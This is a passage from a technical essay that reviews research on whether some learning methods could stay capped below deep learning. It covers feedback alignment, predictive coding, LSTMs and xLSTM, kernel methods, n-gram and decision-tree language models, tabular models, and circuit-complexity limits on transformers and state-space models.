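Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight should change. It passes the output error back one layer at a time, using the same weights that carried the signal forward. Brains are unlikely to learn this way, and backpropagation is awkward to run in parallel because each layer has to wait for the one after it. Researchers have looked for alternatives for both reasons.

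One alternative, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. A network can still learn because its forward weights gradually align with the random ones. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer, so all layers can update at once.

In early tests, plain feedback alignment did well on small image sets but fell well behind backpropagation on ImageNet, according to a 2018 study by Bartunov and colleagues cited in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which compares how far different learning rules have scaled. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) trained a wide range of modern networks with direct feedback alignment and came close to backpropagation on many of them. The gap was larger for transformers, but they in effect suspected a tuning limit, since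 they attributed the gap to a need to rethink common practices for such large and complex networks.

Two years later, Launay co-authored *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022), which tested direct feedback alignment on transformers at a range of sizes. It found no scale at which the compute the method might save was worth the higher loss. This is a strong negative result, partly because it comes from a group that had earlier argued for the method. But it concerns efficiency, and a method can be less efficient than backpropagation at every size and still keep improving as compute grows.

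Modified versions have done better. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that one variant of product feedback alignment, which does not force the backward weights to match the forward ones, reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet with an 18-layer residual network, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation. The ImageNet gap therefore seems limited to the plain version of the method, at least for networks of that size. The comparison includes no results for a 50-layer network or a large language model.

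Predictive coding has a similar record. Each layer predicts a neighbouring layer's activity. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors and then adjusts its weights, using only local information. Very deep versions were hard to train until Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers. They mainly changed the parameterisation, the rules for how the sizes of initial weights and layer outputs depend on the network's width and depth. The networks performed competitively with little tuning, but only on simple classification tasks. The researchers identified several causes of instability and corrected only some. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a longer account of the work, calls it a first step towards more complex architectures.

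Plain feedback alignment on large image sets and direct feedback alignment on transformers still scale badly. Product feedback alignment and predictive coding have overcome their first obstacles, but neither has a published result at the sizes where backpropagation is now routine. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) is one recent attempt at the harder cases.

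### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can use every token in its window directly. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, was the standard recurrent network for language until transformers replaced it. If the LSTM's disadvantage is in the constant A of the scaling law, it needs the same multiple of a transformer's compute to match a transformer at every scale. If the disadvantage is in the exponent α, that multiple grows with scale until the LSTM is close to useless, even though its capability has no cap.

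*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the MIT study mentioned in the first section, compared a modern transformer, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM built using good pre-transformer practice. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about fourfold across the thirtyfold increase in compute given in that section, or roughly as C^0.42, where C is compute. The advantage would have stayed the same if the two networks' scaling laws differed only in their constants. If both networks have the same error floor, the LSTM's scaling exponent is about 60% to 70% of the transformer's, depending on which network's compute the figures refer to.

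That estimate is rough because it rests on two data points, and the larger budget is over 300 million times smaller than GPT-4's. An advantage can also grow with scale without a different exponent. For example, the MIT study analyses the change from an earlier rule for dividing compute, which favoured larger models, to the Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and data together. The benefit of that change depends on scale, but the study does not count it as a shift in the exponent.

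The best evidence that recurrence itself was not the problem comes from xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM's memory and gates. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same compute, xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss than transformers. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, so a comparison by an outside group would be valuable. A lower loss throughout the tested range also doesn't settle which design has the better scaling exponent, because the loss curves could still cross at a larger scale.

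Taken together, the studies suggest that the old LSTM's disadvantage grew with scale and that a better recurrent design removed it over the range tested. This fix was much larger than a shortcut connection, and it came decades after the original. A regulator who had permitted only recurrent networks, on the grounds that they scaled badly, would have had to decide whether xLSTM counted as one. (Whether a fixed-size memory rules out particular computations is a separate question, which theorems can address.)

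### How much a stalled method proves

The history gives little support to the essay's assumption that people working on dead ends "try their best". Shortcut connections were available for years before they solved the depth problem, and multi-step returns were already in the textbooks. Researchers often drop a method because another works better at the time, long before trying every reasonable combination of changes.

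Researchers may also drop a method because of a misleading comparison. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, shows that reinforcement-learning algorithms can rank differently with little data than with a lot, and concludes that a line of research reached incorrect conclusions as a result. The button puzzle is an example of the same reversal. Neglect of a method is therefore weak evidence of a barrier, since we would expect it whether or not the barrier was real.

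The evidence is also biased in the other direction, toward recoveries, because researchers are much more likely to publish a broken plateau than failed attempts to break one. We can't infer from a handful of recoveries what share of stalled methods would recover with more work, and that share could be small.

The best candidates for a lasting barrier are the methods that still don't scale after sustained effort. One-step temporal-difference learning has been central to reinforcement learning for decades, yet it didn't benefit when Wang and colleagues added depth or when Park and colleagues added data. Capable advocates of direct feedback alignment tested it and reported that it did worse than backpropagation at every scale. These failures are stronger evidence of a barrier than neglect would be, although neither method has received nearly as much money as transformers.

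Neither direct feedback alignment nor one-step learning meets the essay's requirements. Direct feedback alignment fails on efficiency, since Filipovich and colleagues found no scale where it was worth using. One-step learning fails on robustness. It did plateau in the experiments, but a developer can escape the plateau by changing the training target to cover 25 steps, and a law would have to forbid that specific change. Methods whose design fixes in advance what they can learn, such as kernel methods and some decision-tree models, are more promising because the case for a limit would not depend on how hard anyone had tried to beat it.

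## Can limiting what a method can learn cap it?

During training, a neural network changes which properties of its input it responds to. Researchers call this feature learning. A designer who wanted a limited method could leave it out by choosing the features in advance, so that training only sets how much weight each one gets. Kernel methods, the leading approach to machine learning before deep learning, work this way, and mathematicians understand them well enough to prove what they cannot do with a given amount of data.

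### Fixed features

A kernel is a function K(x, z) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel, a common choice, equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls exponentially towards 0 as the distance between them grows. To train on n examples, the program first computes K for every pair of them, which gives an n-by-n table. It then solves a system of linear equations for n weights, a₁ to aₙ, so that

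f(x) = a₁·K(x, x₁) + … + aₙ·K(x, xₙ)

comes close to the right answer on every example. A prediction is therefore a weighted vote of the training examples, in which similar examples count for more. Only the weights come from the data. The designer picks K beforehand and it never changes.

In a random features model, the designer takes a neural network with one hidden layer, sets the hidden weights at random, freezes them and trains only the output weights. Each hidden unit is then a fixed, arbitrary feature of the input. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) explains that this model approaches a kernel method as the number of hidden units grows. An ordinary network can also behave like a kernel method if it is so wide that training barely changes its weights.

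Ghorbani and colleagues proved how much data these methods need when each input is a list of d numbers and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Their result covers every rotation-invariant kernel (one for which rotating the whole dataset makes no difference), including the Laplace kernel. With many fewer than d^k examples, such a kernel cannot learn the part of a pattern that has degree k, and it does no better than the best polynomial of degree k − 1.

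Suppose d is 1,000 and the target is x₁³ − 3x₁, which has degree 3 and depends on only one of the thousand inputs. The kernel needs on the order of 1,000³ examples, or a billion, before it beats a constant guess. Because it treats all directions alike, it cannot concentrate on x₁ and has to distinguish the target from cubic patterns in every other direction. There are about 166 million products of three different inputs alone.

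A network that learns features can turn its hidden weights towards the one direction that matters, which reduces the problem to a single input. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) reports a two-layer network that learned a comparable one-direction pattern from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. For d = 1,000, that means thousands of examples, give or take a constant factor, instead of a billion. The network had to go over the same examples many times. When it saw each example only once, it failed to find the direction even with around d² examples.

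The figure of a billion depends on the inputs being evenly spread, but real photographs and documents are far from evenly spread. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a designer who already knows which few directions matter can greatly reduce that number by drawing the random features along them.

### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity problem, the input is n random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among k of them is odd or even. The learner is not told which k bits matter. A learner that has identified all but one of them still predicts the answer no better than chance.

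Fixed features do badly because they must cover every choice of hidden bits in advance. According to *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023), a kernel method needs a number of features that grows as n to a power proportional to k. A trained network can succeed with a number of hidden units that depends on k but not on n.

Networks need a lot of training to find the answer, though. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of small network on problems with n bits, of which only k mattered, with n up to 30 and k up to four. Every kind could solve them, but the number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the known minimum for methods that learn by gradual correction. The error usually stayed near chance for most of that time and then dropped suddenly, so a researcher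 who gave up early would have recorded a plateau. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved that a network can succeed with about n^(k−1) examples, which is a million when three bits out of a thousand matter.

The task itself is much easier than that, so the difficulty comes from how kernels and networks learn. About 27 bits of information are enough to specify which three of a thousand bits matter, and if the examples contain no errors, the school method for solving simultaneous equations finds them quickly.

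A clearer gap between trained networks and fixed features appears when the bits are not evenly random. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, found distributions on which a two-layer network learns sparse parities efficiently and fixed features cannot. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) measures this failure. No kernel of moderate size gets below 1/3 on a standard measure of error where a model that always answers zero scores 1. "Moderate" means that the kernel's number of features and the size of its weights grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A larger kernel can get below 1/3 by including every possible parity as a feature.

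### A steep price instead of a cap

The limit in the first example can be overcome in the same way. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that random-feature models can approximate essentially any function if the number of units grows without bound. The theorems therefore determine the resources needed to reach a given score, but they don't rule out any score.

The compute required does rise steeply with degree. With d = 1,000 and a billion examples, the table of similarities has 10^18 entries. Each takes about 2,000 operations to compute, so filling the table takes around 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a small fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. Degree 4 needs a trillion examples and about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, on the order of a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. Every further degree multiplies the compute by another million. This resembles the rapid growth of the library in the Chinese room, and a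 regulator might reasonably settle for such a barrier if every task that mattered required that much compute.

Nobody has shown that human-level work requires high-degree patterns, so a limit on the degree of pattern a kernel can learn in practice doesn't establish a limit on its ability. Developers can also get around the degree limit through their choice of inputs. If they compute x₁x₂x₃ and add it as an input, that cubic pattern becomes a pattern of degree 1. If they feed the kernel the internal activity of a trained neural network, it gets all of that network's features without having to learn them.

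### Adding feature learning to a kernel

Developers can also make the kernel learn its own features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, did this with a procedure they call a recursive feature machine. It starts by fitting an ordinary kernel method. It then measures how strongly the prediction f responds to a small change in each input, which is the gradient ∇f, and averages the result over the n training examples:

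M = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

M is a table with large entries for the directions that influence the prediction most. The procedure uses M to stretch the input space, so that differences along those directions count for more when the kernel compares two inputs. It then fits the kernel again and repeats.

In one test, the training set was 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour showed which it was. The first fit got every training image right but only 55.8% of new ones. After several rounds the kernel had picked out the star, and accuracy on new images reached 100%. The gain was smaller on 121 ordinary datasets, where the update raised the same kernel's average accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. Conventional neural networks reached 79.4% and took five hours, compared with 40 minutes for the recursive method.

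Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, worked out how much data is saved by a simpler version of the update, which only rescales individual inputs. One of their targets is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, with 200 inputs that are each +1 or −1. A plain kernel still has a large error after 40,000 examples, because the last term has degree 3. But its gradients single out the first three inputs with about 24 examples, because each also appears alone in a term of degree 1. After the program scales up those three inputs and scales down the other 197, it has very little left to learn.

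The number of examples needed then depends on the leap, Zhu and colleagues' term for the largest number of new inputs that the method has to discover at once. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first two terms reveal x₁ and x₂, the third adds only x₃ and the fourth adds only x₄, so the leap is 1 although the degree is 4. They proved that the number of examples needed grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, whereas a plain kernel needs d to the power of the degree. For this function with 500 inputs, that reduces the requirement from about 60 billion examples to something like 500.

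A pure parity of k bits has no simpler terms to start from, so its leap is k and it stays hard to learn, but it is hard for neural networks too. For targets with a leap above 1, Zhu and colleagues put the network's advantage at a factor of only √d. Deep learning therefore also faces the barrier that survives the update, so that barrier is of little use for holding a permitted method below deep learning.

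### When feature learning changes the exponent

These results concern particular patterns. For the smooth scaling curves that developers measure, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a simplified network in which a single setting controls how fast the features change. A number β describes how well the starting features suit the task, and tasks with β below 1 are hard for them. With fixed features, loss falls with training time t as t^(−β). With feature learning, hard tasks improve as

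t^(−2β/(1+β))

and easy tasks keep their old exponent, although their loss may be lower by a constant factor. At β = 0.1, the exponent rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Halving the loss then takes about 45 times as many training steps, compared with 1,024 times for fixed features.

Bordelon and colleagues think most real data falls in the hard group. Their formula fitted networks trained on a million images of handwritten digits. On five million small photographs, the network eventually improved faster than predicted, perhaps because real networks learn new features while their model can only reweight its original ones. Even with fixed features, the model's loss keeps falling towards zero as steps and parameters increase, so fixing the features does not cap it either.

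### Does the update leave the method?

A law could permit only kernels with no feature learning, which would make recursive feature machines illegal. This would be difficult to enforce because a recursive feature machine runs the same kernel program several times with rescaled inputs, and from outside that would look much like a developer trying out several kernels. Developers routinely and legitimately compare dozens of kernels, keep the best and drop inputs that seem irrelevant, which amounts to feature learning by hand.

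Banning one formula would not be enough either. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) gives a different account of how networks learn features, and developers could base another update on it. Getting a wide network that behaves like a kernel to learn features is even easier, because its kernel-like behavior comes from its width and starting weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that narrower networks learn features without any new procedure.

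The update is better seen as an improvement to kernel methods than as a departure from them, because it keeps the same solver and the same kind of prediction and takes only a few extra lines of code. The fixed kernel is therefore not the kind of local maximum that the dead-end proposal requires, since an honest developer making small improvements would move past it.

### Counting instead of learning

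A method could look things up instead of learning any features. An n-gram model predicts the next token by finding where the last n − 1 tokens appeared in its text collection and counting which tokens followed. Traditional versions use n = 5 or less because tables for longer sequences become enormous.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction. Its program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the collection and counts what followed it there. It stores a sorted list of every position in the text rather than a table of counts. The sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a quick search can find the first and last. The full index covers 5 trillion tokens. Sorting one part of it, with 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on a single machine without a GPU.

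The accuracy test used a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, from which the team had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Infini-gram gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built on the same data. With a match of at least 15 tokens, it did so more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words and stock phrases but worse at recalling facts.

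This is about as close as anyone has come to building the Chinese room. It scales horizontally, as the proposal requires, because adding text adds phrases without any training. While the collection stays the same, the method's capability is capped, because the predictions are just counts and extra compute doesn't change them. But a developer can add text, including text written by a more capable AI system, and with enough of it the counts approach the true probabilities for a context of any given length. The amount of text needed grows exponentially with the length of the context, as does the size of the Chinese room's library.

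Infini-gram's weakness is its limited usefulness. Mixing its predictions with a neural model's helps on average. With Infini-gram added, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, predicted test text better than the 70-billion-parameter version did alone. But when the combined system generated text, Infini-gram sometimes supplied a completely irrelevant token and sent the passage off course. Liu and colleagues concluded that Infini-gram was not ready to replace neural models.

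The obvious way to improve a counting model reintroduces learning. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) replaced the counts with small trained components that merge neighbouring tokens in a hierarchy. On simple stories, their "tree-grams" clearly beat infini-gram and the other counting models. They matched the best known predictions with up to about eight tokens of context, but fell behind deep transformers as the context grew towards 32. Their loss kept falling as their capacity increased, while the loss of shallow transformers levelled off. Das and colleagues suspect that better training would narrow the remaining gap. Despite its name, a tree-gram is a kind of neural network, so a developer who took this route would no longer be using a counting method.

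### A language model made of decision trees

The experiment suggested in the dead-end proposal was to build a language model from decision trees, see how coherent its text is, find what size of transformer matches it, and measure its scaling law. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each node compares one number in the input with a threshold and each path ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Practical systems add up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

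Gan, Poggio and colleagues ran most of this experiment a few months earlier in *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (2024). They used XGBoost, a widely used program, to train trees on TinyStories, the collection of simple machine-written stories. They represented each word as a list of 100 numbers and gave the trees a weighted average of the lists for the words so far, with recent words counting most. GPT-4 graded 20-word continuations of 100 story openings, apparently out of ten.

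| Model | Size | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1 million parameters | 4.42 | 2.70 | 6.32 | 3.65 |
| Decision trees | 0.3 million nodes | 7.85 | 4.10 | 7.36 | 5.39 |
| Larger transformer | 33 million parameters | 7.80 | 6.87 | 9.10 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4 | not comparable | 9.93 | 8.51 | 9.32 | 8.24 |

The trees did much better than the proposal's author expected. They matched the larger transformer on grammar and scored between the two transformers on the other measures. But 20 words is a short test, and Gan and colleagues did not measure how the scores change with size, so the scaling law remains unknown.

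The trees also relied on Word2Vec, a small neural network that had already learned which words appear in similar contexts, to supply the 100 numbers for each word. In a second experiment, on four reasoning tasks where guessing scores 50%, trees averaged 63.2% with simple word vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 77.4% with that model's full output. Each task had only 50 test questions, but the 14-point gap is probably real. A rule that permitted only trees would therefore also need to restrict where their inputs come from.

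In theory, letting a decision tree store and reuse intermediate results gets around a severe limit on what it can compute. Gan and colleagues prove that a single tree needs 2^n leaves to compute the parity of n bits directly (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), which is over a billion leaves for 30 bits. A tiny tree is enough if it can store intermediate results, because it can then update the parity one bit at a time. In the same way, a small tree can carry out any computation that uses a fixed amount of memory and time. The proof shows that such trees exist, but not that training would find them.

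### Trees and neural networks on tables

The proposal needs a method that beats deep learning below the cap. Its example, which came from ordinary data analysis, was a fair one for many years. As late as September 2024, Gan and colleagues wrote that groups of decision trees still outperformed neural networks on tabular data, citing work from 2022.

Since then, Noah Hollmann and colleagues have described TabPFN (*Nature*, 2025), a transformer trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. It takes in a new table's rows as input and predicts the missing answers without further training. In effect, its training teaches it to approximate Bayesian inference, the same approach that was expected to give the proposal's capped method its advantage.

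*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a newer version, TabPFN-3, did better than CatBoost, the strongest tree method in its tests, on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose when they do.

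The developers' own reports show larger gaps. On TabArena, a public benchmark, the strongest version in *TabPFN-3* (2026) leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, equivalent to winning about three comparisons in four. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the top ten were all pre-trained table models or automated systems that tune and combine many methods.

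Trees can still contribute to those combined systems. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) trains trees to correct a transformer's predictions, and the combination often beats either one alone. Trees have not hit a ceiling on tabular data, but they no longer have a clear lead, so the proposal has lost its best example of a method that could undercut deep learning.

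## What has been proved about the limits of fixed-depth networks?

The theorems about kernels concern how much data a method needs. Other theorems concern what a network can compute with any weights. These hold for every choice of data, learning rate and training time, so they come closer than any flat curve to proving that a method is a dead end. The best-known early example is more than fifty years old, and it is famous partly because people based a wrong forecast on it.

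### Perceptrons and parity

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s. It has a set of fixed detectors, each of which takes some of the input bits and outputs 0 or 1. The perceptron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights, as in a kernel method.

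Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one detector depends on all n of them. Suppose that no detector depends on more than k bits. Shuffling the bits leaves their parity unchanged, so if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs is on the correct side of the threshold for every input, its average over all shuffles is too. That average depends only on m, the number of ones, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

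No training procedure can overcome this limit, but adding layers can. One layer can find the parity of each pair of bits, the next can combine those results in pairs, and so on. Eight bits take three such rounds, and no unit needs more than two inputs. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, though they wanted research to settle the matter. Backpropagation later gave researchers a practical way to train such networks. The theorem did limit one class of machines, but it was a mistake to expect the same limit in a larger class.

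### Circuit depth

The pairing scheme is a circuit, a network of simple gates in which signals flow from input to output without looping back. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. Gates in the same round can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. If each pairing counts as one step, eight bits need a depth of 3 and a million bits need a depth of 20.

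Networks need less depth when their gates are more powerful. Suppose a gate can switch on when at least j of its inputs are on, and the first round has n such gates, one for each j from 1 to n. If the input contains m ones, the first m gates switch on. A final gate then subtracts the number of even-numbered gates that are on from the number of odd-numbered gates that are on. The result is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even, so two rounds are enough to determine whether the number of ones is odd for an input of any length.

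TC0 is the class of problems that vote-counting circuits can solve with the same depth at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

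The proof converts each layer into a circuit. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average over other tokens, and a small network then processes each result separately. Vote-counting gates can add up n short numbers in a fixed number of rounds, so each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, as does a fixed stack of layers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that the limit holds even if the model's width and precision both grow as a power of the input length.

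The theorem applies only when the model answers without writing out intermediate steps. If it writes out steps and uses them as input, it passes through its layers again for every new token, which the proof doesn't cover.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel training lets developers use thousands of chips on one model. If they are right, an architecture that is not limited to TC0 may have to give up some of the speed that made transformers worth scaling.

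### Tracking swaps

TC0 is a limit only if some task of interest lies outside it. The standard candidate is keeping track of swaps. For example, five balls stand in a row, and a text says to swap balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on. The task is to say where ball 5 ends up.

Parity is a simpler task of the same type, with a light switch in place of the balls. Each 1 flips the switch, and only the number of flips matters, whereas the order of swaps also matters when tracking balls. With four balls or fewer, a circuit can still break the problem into a fixed number of counting steps, but with five the algebra that makes this possible fails. Most experts believe that no circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can track five balls, though nobody has proved this. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that following a chess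 game is at least as hard as tracking five balls if the text gives only the starting square and destination of each move.

If a task lies outside TC0, a fixed-depth model must get some inputs wrong, but it might still be right on almost all of them. Proving a cap therefore requires a limit on the model's score. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and moderate size can reach. For a version of the swap task with 60 possible arrangements, the ceiling on long sequences is no better than guessing, assuming the same unproved belief about circuits. The researchers also trained small transformers to answer this task without written working. The models tracked the sequence correctly up to a length set by their number of layers, and accuracy collapsed on longer inputs.

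### State-space models

Recurrent networks handle swaps easily. They hold the current arrangement in memory and update it after each swap, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the input. State-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba, appear to work the same way. They read one token at a time and update a memory h of fixed size:

h_i = A_i·h_(i−1) + B_i·x_i

Here x_i is the current token, the table A_i determines what happens to the old memory, and B_i determines what the token adds to it. To make training fast, designers restricted A_i. In some models A_i is the same for every token, and in others it is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the memory separately and cannot move one into another's place.

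Merrill and colleagues proved that either restriction keeps the model within TC0, because a circuit can compute the whole chain of updates in a fixed number of rounds. In their experiments, a recurrent network learned to track permutations with one layer, but S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers could not learn the task for longer sequences.

A regulator might hope for a result like this, since it proves a limit on a popular family of models for every possible setting of the weights. But the same paper also removes the limit by letting A_i be a full table that depends on the current token. With that change, a single layer learned the task and could still run in parallel. The paper leaves open whether the change is practical in large language models. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) has since made a similar change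 to a later member of the family, and one block of the modified model can track swaps. The limit therefore holds for models with a restricted A_i, but a developer can move a model out of that class by changing one component.

### How much one layer can pass on

Another line of proof counts bits and needs no assumption about circuits. The task is to look up one fact and use it to look up another. A prompt lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, and the question is what John's mother does for a living. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably if

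H(d + 1)p < n·log₂ n

where n is the number of people, H is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side), d is how many numbers each head produces and p is the number of bits in each.

The proof uses three characters. Faye knows every profession, Grace knows every mother and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which name matters, so she has to send her whole list. If there are n possible professions, that takes n·log₂ n bits. With a shorter message, at least two different lists would produce the same message, and Xavier would get some question wrong. The part of an attention layer that reads the profession sentences is in Faye's position. It passes on only d + 1 numbers per head and computes them before any other part of the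 layer has found John's mother.

For one layer with GPT-3's dimensions (96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number), the left side is about 198,000 bits. The theorem applies once the prompt describes more than about 14,400 people. At 30,000 people, it guarantees an error rate of at least 19% on random questions. Such prompts are long but not unrealistic. However, GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a second layer can look up the profession once the first has found the mother. For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues had to rely on another unproved assumption, this one about computer memory.

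Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof for several layers that needs no such assumption. Their task is a chain of L lookups, and the prompt gives the list for the last lookup first. Chatbots use decoders, transformers in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A decoder therefore processes the early lists without any information about which entries it will need. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that an L-layer decoder cannot solve the task if

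Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve it with a very modest width.

The theorem rules out no real model on any real prompt. For one layer and a million tokens, the right side is about 2.4, so the theorem excludes only models with a total width of two bits or less. A single layer with GPT-3's dimensions would need a prompt of around 10^85 tokens before the theorem applied, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers, even a two-bit model would need about 10^77 tokens. The theorem is important because it shows that such a proof is possible.

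Extending this lower bound to encoders may be difficult, because the argument relies on the fact that each token in a decoder can't draw on later ones. In an encoder, it can. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a lower bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit theory, because the usual techniques fail for gates that count.

### Two recent claims of a ceiling

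*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, reports a ceiling much closer to everyday use. Its abstract claims to prove that accuracy has a ceiling "set by architecture alone" that no amount of training can move. It puts the ceiling at 19 to 31 reasoning steps across twelve transformers, even when the models write out their working. If this were a theorem, it would be almost exactly what the dead-end proposal requires.

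The theorem and the numbers come from different places. Guo's theorem assumes that small errors inside the network grow in a particular way from one step to the next. It then concludes that the horizon (the depth of reasoning at which a model becomes unreliable) grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, multiplied by a slowly growing function of width. It contains no specific number of steps. The numbers come from testing models between GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 13B on long addition, proof checking and finding routes through grids. Guo fitted the results with

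horizon = 2.74 · ln(layers) · √ln(width)

and the range from 19 to 31 is where this fit predicts that a new model's horizon would fall, with 95% probability. The body of the thesis keeps the two apart. It labels the formula a measurement and describes the horizon as a limit on what finite models achieve in practice, distinct from an impossibility.

Even as a measurement, the formula does not describe a cap, because its value grows without limit as developers add layers, though slowly. Doubling the 32 layers of Llama-2 7B would add five or six steps. The figure also depends on what counts as failure. A separate paper with the same title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), puts the horizon at about 20 steps if the model has to be right half the time, but about 2.4 steps if it has to be right 95% of the time.

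The units are also unclear. Guo defines depth as the number of written steps multiplied by the number of layers, so a 12-step argument on a 32-layer model has a depth of 384, far past the horizon of 27 measured for that model. Under the thesis, the same argument has a depth of only 12 and is considered safe.

Another theorem in the thesis limits what fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model) can achieve beyond the horizon. For a model with a horizon of 27, Guo gives the limit at 40 steps as about 68% accuracy, up to an unspecified constant. Fine-tuning recovered 3.2 percentage points in the experiment, which is consistent with the bound, but a far larger recovery would have been consistent too.

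The experiments by He, Fan and colleagues count strongly against a ceiling that training cannot move. Guo's formula gives a four-layer transformer a horizon of about ten steps at any ordinary width. The four-layer models that He, Fan and colleagues trained to write down the running result after every move tracked permutations perfectly at every length tested, up to 128 moves. These models avoided the growth of errors that Guo assumes, so it cannot be a property of every transformer. The twelve-model results are better read as describing how some models released up to 2024 behaved on three tasks.

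In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) more carefully separate what they have proved from what they expect. They describe three obstacles for a model with a fixed budget for each token. They prove the first two outright: a model with a fixed-size memory cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and a model with a fixed window cannot use anything outside it. The third is that a fixed stack of attention layers cannot carry out long sequences of dependent steps, which rests on the same belief about TC0 as the swap-task result.

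A fixed-size memory also rules some tasks out, which settles a question left over from recurrent networks. A memory of 64 numbers with 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits, enough for about thirty random ten-digit telephone numbers, and no training can make it hold a thousand. In one of the paper's experiments, a model with a 64-number memory failed at exact recall 99.4% of the time, and adding a single attention layer over the whole text eliminated the failures.

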